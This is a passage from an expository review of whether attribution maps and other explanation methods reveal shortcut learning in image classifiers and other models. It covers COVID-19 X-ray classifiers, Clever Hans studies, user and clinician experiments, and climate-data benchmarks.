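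The researchers separated these possibilities by editing X-rays by hand. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that markers and shoulder position can greatly change the output, but not how often they determine the classification.

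### Suspicion came before the explanations

The researchers suspected shortcuts from the start because there was so little training data for a new disease, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked. They ran the external test next, then used the explanations. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, which quotes DeGrave and Janizek, also puts the test before the explanations.

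Others had found similar problems without using explanation methods. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) tested networks on X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's average rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (April 2020), Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray to hide most of the lungs, then trained a network to recognise which of four collections an image came from. The network could tell any two collections apart with an AUC of at least 0.92. This test takes little effort and does not require data from a new hospital, but it does not show which features reveal the source.

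The explanations could reveal shortcuts that also worked at new hospitals, which the external test could not. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy on the external test. The researchers also found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such shortcuts.

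*COVIDNet-CT* (2020) describes a classifier for CT scans whose early versions relied on imaging artifacts and the tables that patients lay on. Its developers report that they discovered this during development by examining explanations, and that the final version relies mainly on abnormalities in the lungs.

An audit with explanations can also miss a problem. Wang and colleagues used an explanation method to check that COVID-Net relied on relevant parts of the X-ray, yet the Allen School later counted it among the faulty models. The evidence against any one published model is indirect, because DeGrave and colleagues mostly recreated models from their developers' descriptions. Still, a small audit could fail because, according to Janizek, a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and the problems become clear only over many.

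### Grouping attribution maps to find a shortcut

Examining many maps by eye is slow. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to automate much of this work. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from its questioner.

Researchers studied two classifiers of everyday photographs, a neural network and a model built with an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses with high accuracy on the test set. They explained the classifiers' outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. For the neural network, the resulting maps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, they often highlighted the lower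 left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the model's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse. In this case, the explanations came before any drop in performance.

People first noticed the tag on individual maps. An automatic method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), then found it again without anyone specifying what to look for. SpRAy computes a map for every image in a class and connects the maps in a network, with stronger links between more similar maps. It then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links to the rest. The number of groups can be estimated by counting the eigenvalues close to zero in a matrix built from the links. Four nearly separate groups, for example, give four eigenvalues close to zero and a clearly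 larger fifth. A person can then look at a few images from each group.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's explanation maps for horse images into four groups. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other surroundings in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

The aeroplane case is better evidence that grouping can reveal an unsuspected shortcut. The researchers had already examined maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with how the neural network classified aeroplanes. SpRAy separated out a group in which the maps marked the borders of the image. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. However, SpRAy relies on differences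 between maps, so if a model used the same shortcut for every image in a class, no separate group would stand out and a person would have to spot the problem in the maps.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The COVID-19 and horse classifiers learned from labelled images. An unsupervised model learns from data without such labels, for example by matching pictures with their captions. It turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and developers can train many small classifiers on these lists. A shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier trained on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for these shortcuts.

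They returned to COVID-19 in one of their cases. They used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and captions, to represent X-rays from the GitHub repository and the American hospital, then trained a classifier on those representations. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the American hospital correctly but misclassified 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19. The test set contained only 25 such images, so that rate is imprecise.

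The researchers then explained why the model treated two X-rays as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the matching numbers in two representations and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, makes an LRP map for each of these numbers in both images and combines the maps:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here Φ*ₖ* is the *k*-th number in the representation, *x* and *x′* are the two images, and ⊗ multiplies every pixel score in one map by every pixel score in the other. The result shows which parts of the two images together make them similar. For pairs of positive X-rays, these were the written annotations. BiLRP did not require information about which collection the images came from, although the researchers had chosen a combination of sources known to encourage shortcuts.

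Kauffmann and colleagues also tested general image models and detectors of manufacturing defects. In each case, they changed the test conditions so that the suspected shortcut no longer helped:

| Task and model | What the model relied on | Change in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, CLIP | Text and logos | Logo added to every image | 85.0% accuracy | 80.5% |
| Fish, SimCLR | People in the picture | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 82.2% accuracy | 78.6% |
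| Fish, Barlow Twins | People in the picture | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 83.1% accuracy | 75.6% |
| Product defects, D2Neighbors | Very fine image detail | Smoother method of shrinking images | 0.92 F1 | 0.80 |
| Product defects, PatchCore | Very fine image detail | Smoother method of shrinking images | 0.92 F1 | 0.85 |

The F1 score combines the share of defects that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Part of the drop on fish may reflect harder images, since an ordinary supervised network also fell from 86.2% to 84.2%. D2Neighbors compares a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of flawless products. It missed 4% of defects before the change and 26% after, even though the new images were better quality.

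The researchers also used the explanations to repair the models. Removing the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy on images with logos back to 85.0%. Blurring the images before they reached D2Neighbors raised its score under the new conditions to 0.93. The researchers describe their study as the first to show that such shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every defect or anomaly detector it examined used them in at least some cases.

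### What made the shortcuts recognisable

Most of these successes involved a shortcut in a particular place, such as a letter or a logo, which an attribution map can mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that positive and negative images in the COVID-Net dataset also differed in sharpness and contrast. Like the sepia tone that LIME cannot capture, these properties belong to the whole image. The researchers detected them by training models to test for each property. With D2Neighbors, the pixel maps mostly marked real defects but also showed some unexplained signal in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues traced that signal to very fine detail only by recalculating the explanation in terms of coarse and fine patterns.

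Large numbers of images also helped. SpRAy needs enough maps to form groups, and DeGrave and colleagues could compare thousands of X-rays to see that the markers differed consistently between sources.

Someone also had to recognise the marked feature as irrelevant. This is easy for a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but harder for the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm to look for COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues took its prominence as a likely sign that patients had been positioned differently. But *COVIDNet-CT* expresses the hope that explanations will help clinicians discover new visual signs of infection. A map that marks the diaphragm could reflect either positioning or a new sign of infection, and finding out which takes a further experiment, like the one with the shoulders.

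## Experiments on whether people detect hidden flaws with explanations

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that COVID-19 classifiers used shortcuts when they made their attribution maps, so their success does not show whether explanations would alert someone who suspects nothing. To test this, researchers need models whose flaws they know but the users do not. Several groups have run such experiments with model builders, hospital clinicians and members of the public. Explanations sometimes made people hesitate over a flawed model but seldom led them to reject it.

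### Planting a shortcut

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. The paper examines whether post hoc explanations would reveal the problem.

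They used three tasks: grading arthritis in knee X-rays, recognising ten breeds of dog, and sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. In each task, they altered the training images of a single class, which for the hand X-rays was the pre-puberty class. One version of the training set had the hospital tag "MGH" on every pre-puberty image, another had vertical stripes, and a third had a blurred background. A model trained on the tagged set could recognise the pre-puberty class without using the bones.

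The researchers then confirmed that the models really did rely on the planted signals. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the altered class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched its answer to that class. For a model *f*, a signal *c* and a class *j*, this gives

$$\text{score}(f,c,j) = P\bigl(f(x_c)=j \mid f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

where *x* is an image without the signal, *x*_*c* is the same image with the signal added, and *P* is the probability over such images. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

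Researchers can calculate this score without an explanation method, but they have to suspect the signal first. Explanations can therefore add the most when nobody suspects the signal.

### Attribution maps of sound and flawed models

The researchers tested four attribution methods, including gradient maps. To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index, which gives 1 for identical images. They treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three main measures compare different pairs of maps. For gradient maps of the hand X-rays, the average values were:

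| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Flawed model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map marking only the signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Unknown signal | Flawed and sound models' maps of an image without the signal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | Flawed and sound models' maps of an image with the signal | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A good method would have a high value for the known signal and low values for the other two measures. The 0.65 means the flawed model's maps moderately resembled a map of the tag alone, so a user who already suspected the tag could probably have confirmed it. The value for the blurred background was only 0.21, so the maps would have given little support to a user who correctly suspected the background.

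The false-alarm value of 0.51 means that the two models' maps of tagged images were moderately similar, even though the sound model ignored the tag. A variant of this measure, which compares the sound model's maps directly with the ideal map of the tag, gave 0.56, not far below the flawed model's 0.65. For the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely than the flawed model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted on a map would therefore have learned little about whether the model relied on it.

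Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps do not reveal a tag the user does not know about. The value of 0.37 gives this conclusion little support, because on their own scale it indicates weak similarity. The flawed and sound models therefore produced noticeably different maps even for images without a tag. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, had a value of 0.75, which fits the conclusion better. But earlier work had found that methods of this type produce much the same map whatever the weights in a network's later layers, which may explain the high similarity.

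A difference between the two maps would help only a user who could see both, and the engineer has no sound version of her model to compare it with. Two sound models trained from different random weights might also produce maps that differ this much, but the published tables do not include that comparison. Although a value near 1 would mean that nobody could tell the models apart from these maps, a low value does not mean that the engineer would notice anything wrong.

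The unknown-signal measure also assumes that users who do not know about the tag see only untagged images. In practice, someone browsing maps of the training images may come across a tagged image by chance, which is how people first noticed the source tag on the horse photographs. The measure therefore describes a harder situation than many users face.

### Concept tests and influential training images

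Concept tests worked better for the visible signals. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as the concept, the test detected the flawed model's reliance on that signal, and the method raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. The method had difficulty detecting the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

To simulate a user who did not know about the tag, the researchers tested only six concepts that a radiologist would use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. The flawed and sound models did not differ significantly on these concepts. This does not prove their results were the same, but it would have given the engineer no reason to worry.

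Software can also propose concepts, so that a person doesn't have to think of them. One method cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Mask of Truth* notes a similar limitation in medical imaging, where techniques for detecting biases often look for a single type of bias and rely on prior knowledge of it.

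Rankings of influential training images also helped only if the user knew to examine an image with the tag. For such an image, the flawed model's top-ranked training images were more likely to have the tag too, which a user could notice. A common quality check measures what share of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the image being examined. This share rose when the model relied on a shortcut, so a user who took a high share as a good sign would have trusted the flawed model more.

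### Two hundred people judge a model

The similarity of two maps is only indirect evidence of what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

The participants judged models that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Some participants saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Others saw concept tests or influential training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. All of them rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

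| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had received no warning gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three types of explanation, a statistically significant difference for every type. Explanations therefore made people less willing to deploy the flawed model, but they did not reject it, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The median was 2 only among participants who had received a warning and saw concept tests.

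Unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concept tests rated the sound model 4 and the flawed one 3, so they seem to have responded to something about the flawed model. But those who saw influential training images rated both models 3, which looks more like general caution.

Hesitation can be enough for monitoring if it leads someone to run a further test. The researchers concluded that no method was effective without a warning, which is fair if a user has to reject the model immediately but too harsh if doubt about a flawed model counts as success. However, a rating of 3 may come from someone who has no opinion, and it does not show that anyone could have named the tag. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. Warned participants who saw only predictions gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 and the sound one a 3, which is hard to explain except as noise.

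### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that an explanation may contain information about a shortcut even if people cannot see it. To measure this information, they replaced the human user with another machine-learning model, which they used to detect flawed models.

The researchers planted a signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise) in images of simple shapes. For each signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models and produced explanations of their outputs. They trained the detector to tell flawed from sound models using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on those from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the detector's accuracy on this test, so guessing gives 0.5.

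With heat maps, the detector scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes, depending on the signal, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. With influential training images, it scored between 0.68 and 0.89 across both sets of shapes, and with concepts, between 0.57 and 0.74. On the three-dimensional shapes, the heat maps revealed the flaw to the detector even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class, though the researchers saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

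They also criticised the similarity measures from the earlier study. For a simple task with a planted stripe, they constructed ideal heat maps, which marked the stripe whenever they were meant to reveal reliance on it, and maps of random noise. The unknown-signal measure, where lower is better, barely distinguished them: the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images score close to zero, so the research groups may have scaled their images differently. If so, labels such as "weak" and "high" similarity do not carry over from one study to another.

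The detector learned from 140 models labeled as flawed or not, and the flawed ones all relied on the signal it later had to detect. A scientist would not have this help. Anyone who can build such a collection already knows the signal and could test a model by pasting it onto some images. Cardozo and colleagues showed that the information exists, but not how to extract it when the shortcut is unknown.

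### The cost of false alarms

An explanation method that reveals some flaws may still be a poor guide if it often casts doubt on sound models. Suppose, for example, that 10% of models are flawed, and that a review of their explanations flags 60% of the flawed models and 40% of the sound ones. Only one in seven flagged models would then be flawed.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed, and the review flags 60 of these. It also flags 360 of the 900 sound models. That makes 420 flagged models, of which 60, or about 14%, are flawed:

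$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14$$

A flag raises the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to 14%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 7%, so either result is only weak evidence.

In this example, reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the review caught every flawed model but still flagged 40% of the sound ones, about 22% of the flagged models would be flawed. If it still caught only 60% of the flawed models but flagged 5% of the sound ones, about 57% of the flagged models would be flawed.

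Even the weak review would save some work. Suppose researchers follow up each flag with an external test that always gives the right answer. They would need seven tests for every flawed model they found, compared with ten if they chose models at random. But they would miss 40 of the 100 flawed models.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends looking for the causes of errors by comparing the most important features in correct and incorrect predictions. This comparison is more informative than reading explanations one at a time, although according to the checklist, the same features may dominate both groups. It also requires enough cases with known answers to tell which predictions were wrong.

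### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might spot a flaw that a mixed group of participants would miss. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

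Each clinician saw nine cases and made three assessments of each, one per disease. According to the medical news site MDedge, clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the researchers defined accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

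Three of the six AI cases had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction. The biased models' heat maps marked irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of elderly patients, so they contained evidence of the flaw.

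Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.3% to 77.8%. The models changed it as follows:

| Predictions shown | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

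Biased predictions reduced accuracy to about 62% without heat maps and 64% with them. The researchers estimated the difference at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study could not establish whether the heat maps helped. It also could not rule out a substantial benefit, since an improvement of 7.2 points would have undone nearly two thirds of the harm. But accuracy stayed clearly below the baseline even with the heat maps, so they did not protect adequately against biased predictions.

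Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. In this case, a clinician had to see that the map marked bone, connect low bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of disease. The ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a map marking bone may be hard to tell from one marking lung.

The study gives limited evidence about scientists auditing a model. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions and could not run further tests, whereas DeGrave and colleagues could examine thousands of X-rays and edit them. The study's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, so a clinician who noticed a problem with the model but still chose the wrong diagnosis would have counted as a failure.

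The clinicians had an advantage over many scientists who use opaque models, because they had other evidence about each patient and were right in nearly three quarters of assessments without AI. The clinicians' results are therefore more worrying for scientists who accept outputs one at a time than for those who audit a model.

### Other studies with clinicians

Evidence that explanations help experts catch errors is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight (15.7%) of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with heat maps as well. The predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further increase was not statistically significant. These averages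 combine scans the AI got right with scans it got wrong, so they cannot show whether the maps helped the surgeons catch its mistakes.

Another of the eight studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM heat maps high ratings for understandability and trust. A third study randomly assigned 118 non-experts to different types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither set of ratings shows whether people would stop trusting a model when it was wrong.

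Some studies have found a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made diagnoses more accurate, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, even an explanation with no useful content will raise accuracy if it persuades people to follow the advice more often. The result supports providing explanations with a reliable model, but it does not show that explanations help people reject bad advice.

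### Why a correct explanation may not help

Explanations may reassure people without informing them because people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews evidence that people often overestimate how well they understand something. This illusion is stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts or procedures. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, even though they had no basis for this. People also prefer simple, quantitative explanations, which can make them feel they understand something even when they don't.

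A heat map or a ranked list of features has these attractions. An ecologist who sees a heat map centred on the bird may feel that she knows how her classifier distinguishes two gull species, when she knows only which pixels affected the output. She could test her understanding by predicting how the classifier will label a set of hazy photographs before she runs it. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are as prone to these illusions as other people, but most of the experiments they cite did not involve scientists reading explanations of models.

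People who really understand a model may still miss its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's predictions and its formula, while others saw only the predictions. The formula added a fixed amount for each bathroom and each square foot, and one version used six more features. Because the formula was the model itself, it was a faithful explanation. People who saw the shorter formula were the best at predicting the model's prices.

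The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, produced the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the model's price.

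Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so people paid less attention to the apartment. Their later experiments fit this account. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors about as well as those who did not. In the fourth, the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference.

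These experiments provide better evidence of distraction than of false reassurance. In the first, people who saw the short formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature version without its formula. The second found no significant difference in confidence. The participants were laypeople working with a simple model, and scientists might have reacted differently.

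Both changes that helped would be easy to adopt in research. The ecologist could identify some of the gulls herself before seeing the classifier's labels, and software could warn her about photographs that differ from most of the training images. The software could flag hazy photographs even if nobody had thought of haze in advance, but not if many of the training photographs were hazy too.

The visible formula did help the researchers find the model's weakness. They saw how much it added for each bathroom and realised that the model would overprice a small apartment with several bathrooms, so they used one as the test case. They write that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants saw the same formula, but they were trying to estimate a price, while the researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail.

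## Climate data with known answers: whether attribution maps describe the model

An attribution map, unlike the apartment-price formula, can describe the model incorrectly, and its users usually have nothing to check it against. To address this problem, climate researchers have created synthetic data for which they know the correct explanation in advance.

### A climate made of known parts

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, set a network an artificial task. It receives a map of sea-surface temperatures at 458 points around the globe, expressed as departures from the seasonal average, and predicts one number that stands for the climate of some region. The researchers generated a million maps at random, with temperatures in different places correlated as they are in real observations. They then gave every point *i*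 its own function *Cᵢ* and added up the results to get the target:

$$F(X) = C_1(X_1) + C_2(X_2) + \cdots + C_{458}(X_{458})$$

Each function is made of connected straight segments and passes through zero, so unusually warm water at a point can have a stronger effect than unusually cool water. Because the target is the sum of these functions, each point's true contribution is the value of its own function, measured from a baseline where every point is at its average temperature.

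The network trained on 900,000 maps and accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the target on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. The researchers wanted a nearly perfect fit because the true contributions are calculated from the function, so they describe the network only if it has learned that function.

For every test map, they correlated each method's scores with the true contributions. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

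| Method | Score for each point | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Rate of change of the output | About 0 |
| Gradient times input | Rate of change times the temperature | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Average rate of change on the way from the baseline, times the distance from it | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion | Change in the output after resetting the temperature to zero | About 0.8 |
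| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), z rule | Share of the output, counting positive and negative signals | About 0.8 |

Gradients did badly because they measure how sensitive the target is to each input, rather than how much each input contributes to it. Suppose that warming at one location always raises the target. The gradient there is positive in every month, but the location's contribution is positive when the water is warmer than average and negative when it is cooler. Over many locations, the signs match about half the time. A gradient map can therefore describe the model correctly and still mislead someone who reads it as a map of contributions.

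Another common version of LRP, the α1β0 rule, has a different flaw. It passes on only positive signals between units, so every score takes the sign of the prediction. In one test map, the Atlantic had lowered the target, but the rule marked the whole ocean as having raised it.

### Why the best methods did not score higher

Much of the evidence suggests that the correlation is 0.8 rather than 1 because of the network, not the attribution methods. If occlusion were applied to the true function, resetting one temperature would remove exactly that point's contribution and leave the other terms unchanged, so the correlation would be 1. Any shortfall for occlusion must therefore come from the difference between the network and the function. A network that predicts almost perfectly can still attribute different contributions to each place than the function does, perhaps because neighbouring temperatures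 rise and fall together, so shifting weight from one to another barely changes the prediction.

The linear regression is another example. Gradient times input gives the exact contributions to a linear model's output for a zero baseline, yet its average correlation with the truth was only about 0.55. The maps correctly described a model that had learned the wrong function. An explanation can therefore score low on this benchmark because it accurately describes a flawed model, which is what someone monitoring the model would want it to do.

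The benchmark is also easier than most real problems because its target is a sum of separate functions, with no interactions between inputs. When inputs do interact, as in the genetic risk score *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *ab*, different methods can divide the *ab* term differently between *a* and *b*.

### Lost signs, noise and zeros

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a harder benchmark for convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The task was to classify pictures of square and circular frames by which shape covered more area. Every pixel in a square frame counts towards "square", and every pixel in a circular frame counts against it. The network classified more than 99% of the pictures correctly.

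The methods that had done best on the ocean maps were no longer the best in the examples. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the ground truth. A version of LRP that uses different rules in different layers reached 0.8 to 0.9, while the α1β0 rule reached only 0.1 to 0.2.

The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most versions of LRP still changed drastically, giving the body of each frame a score of zero because its pixels were now zero. The same thing can happen when a scientist changes units. A temperature of 0 °C gets a score of zero from gradient times input, however much the model relies on it. In kelvin, the same temperature is about 273, and its score may be large.

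The paper reports that gradient-based methods gave results too noisy to interpret on simulated weather maps. The network used for these maps was almost twice as deep, and gradients tend to look more like random noise as layers are added. The paper concludes that no method is best in every case and recommends interpreting the results of several together.

### The baseline decides the question

Switching from Celsius to kelvin moves zero from the freezing point of water to absolute zero, so it can unintentionally change a baseline of zero. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline can matter. They used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. Their network received a temperature map for one year of one simulation and estimated the global temperature averaged over all 80. Averaging largely cancels natural fluctuations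 such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and leaves the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

For one simulation's map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. The researchers explained this number against four baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Broad band from 55°S to 55°N |
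| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

In each case, the scores add up to the difference in the third column. With the zero baseline, they address why the planet is not at freezing point, and the map highlights the warmth of the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 baseline, they address why 2022 was warmer than the early industrial period, which is closer to what a climate scientist would want to know.

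The genetic risk score shows why both kinds of answer can be correct. For a patient with both variants (*a* = *b* = 1), the score is 6. Its Shapley values depend on whom the patient is compared with:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Difference to explain | Value for *a* | Value for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variant, (0,0) | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Variant *a* only, (1,0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

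The second baseline already includes *a*, so *a* gets 0 and *b* gets all 3 points of the increase from 3 to 6. The values 3.5 and 2.5 explain this patient's higher risk relative to someone with neither variant, and 0 and 3 explain it relative to someone who carries only *a*.

A score of 0 for *a* does not mean that the model ignores it, since removing *a* from this patient would lower the model's output by 4. If *a* recorded which laboratory processed the sample, comparing the patient with others from the same laboratory would give *a* a score of 0 and hide the model's use of this shortcut. A well-chosen baseline can help reveal what a model does ignore. In the climate simulation, 2025 had a strong El Niño-related pattern, and its map differed from that of 2022 in the tropical Pacific. The explanation that used 2025 as the baseline did not highlight that region, which is evidence that the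 network had learned to disregard such fluctuations.

### Maps that survive random weights

For most scientific models, the true contribution of each input is unknown, so attribution maps cannot be checked against it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that does not need this information. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and recalculated the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change.

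When the researchers randomised the later layers, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation barely did. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning anything. Such a map can look convincing without showing what the network has learned.

Critics have questioned how much the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results reflected the tasks rather than the methods. If an image contains one object on a blank background, even very different networks may respond mainly to the object. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. Units that were strongly active before are still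 likely to contribute strongly to the output, so a correct map should change only partly.

Binder and colleagues also showed that uninformative maps can do very well on the test. A method that produced new random numbers each time would pass, because its maps would always change. Failing badly is still a good reason to distrust a method, as it was for guided backpropagation, but how much its maps change is a poor way to rank it against other methods.

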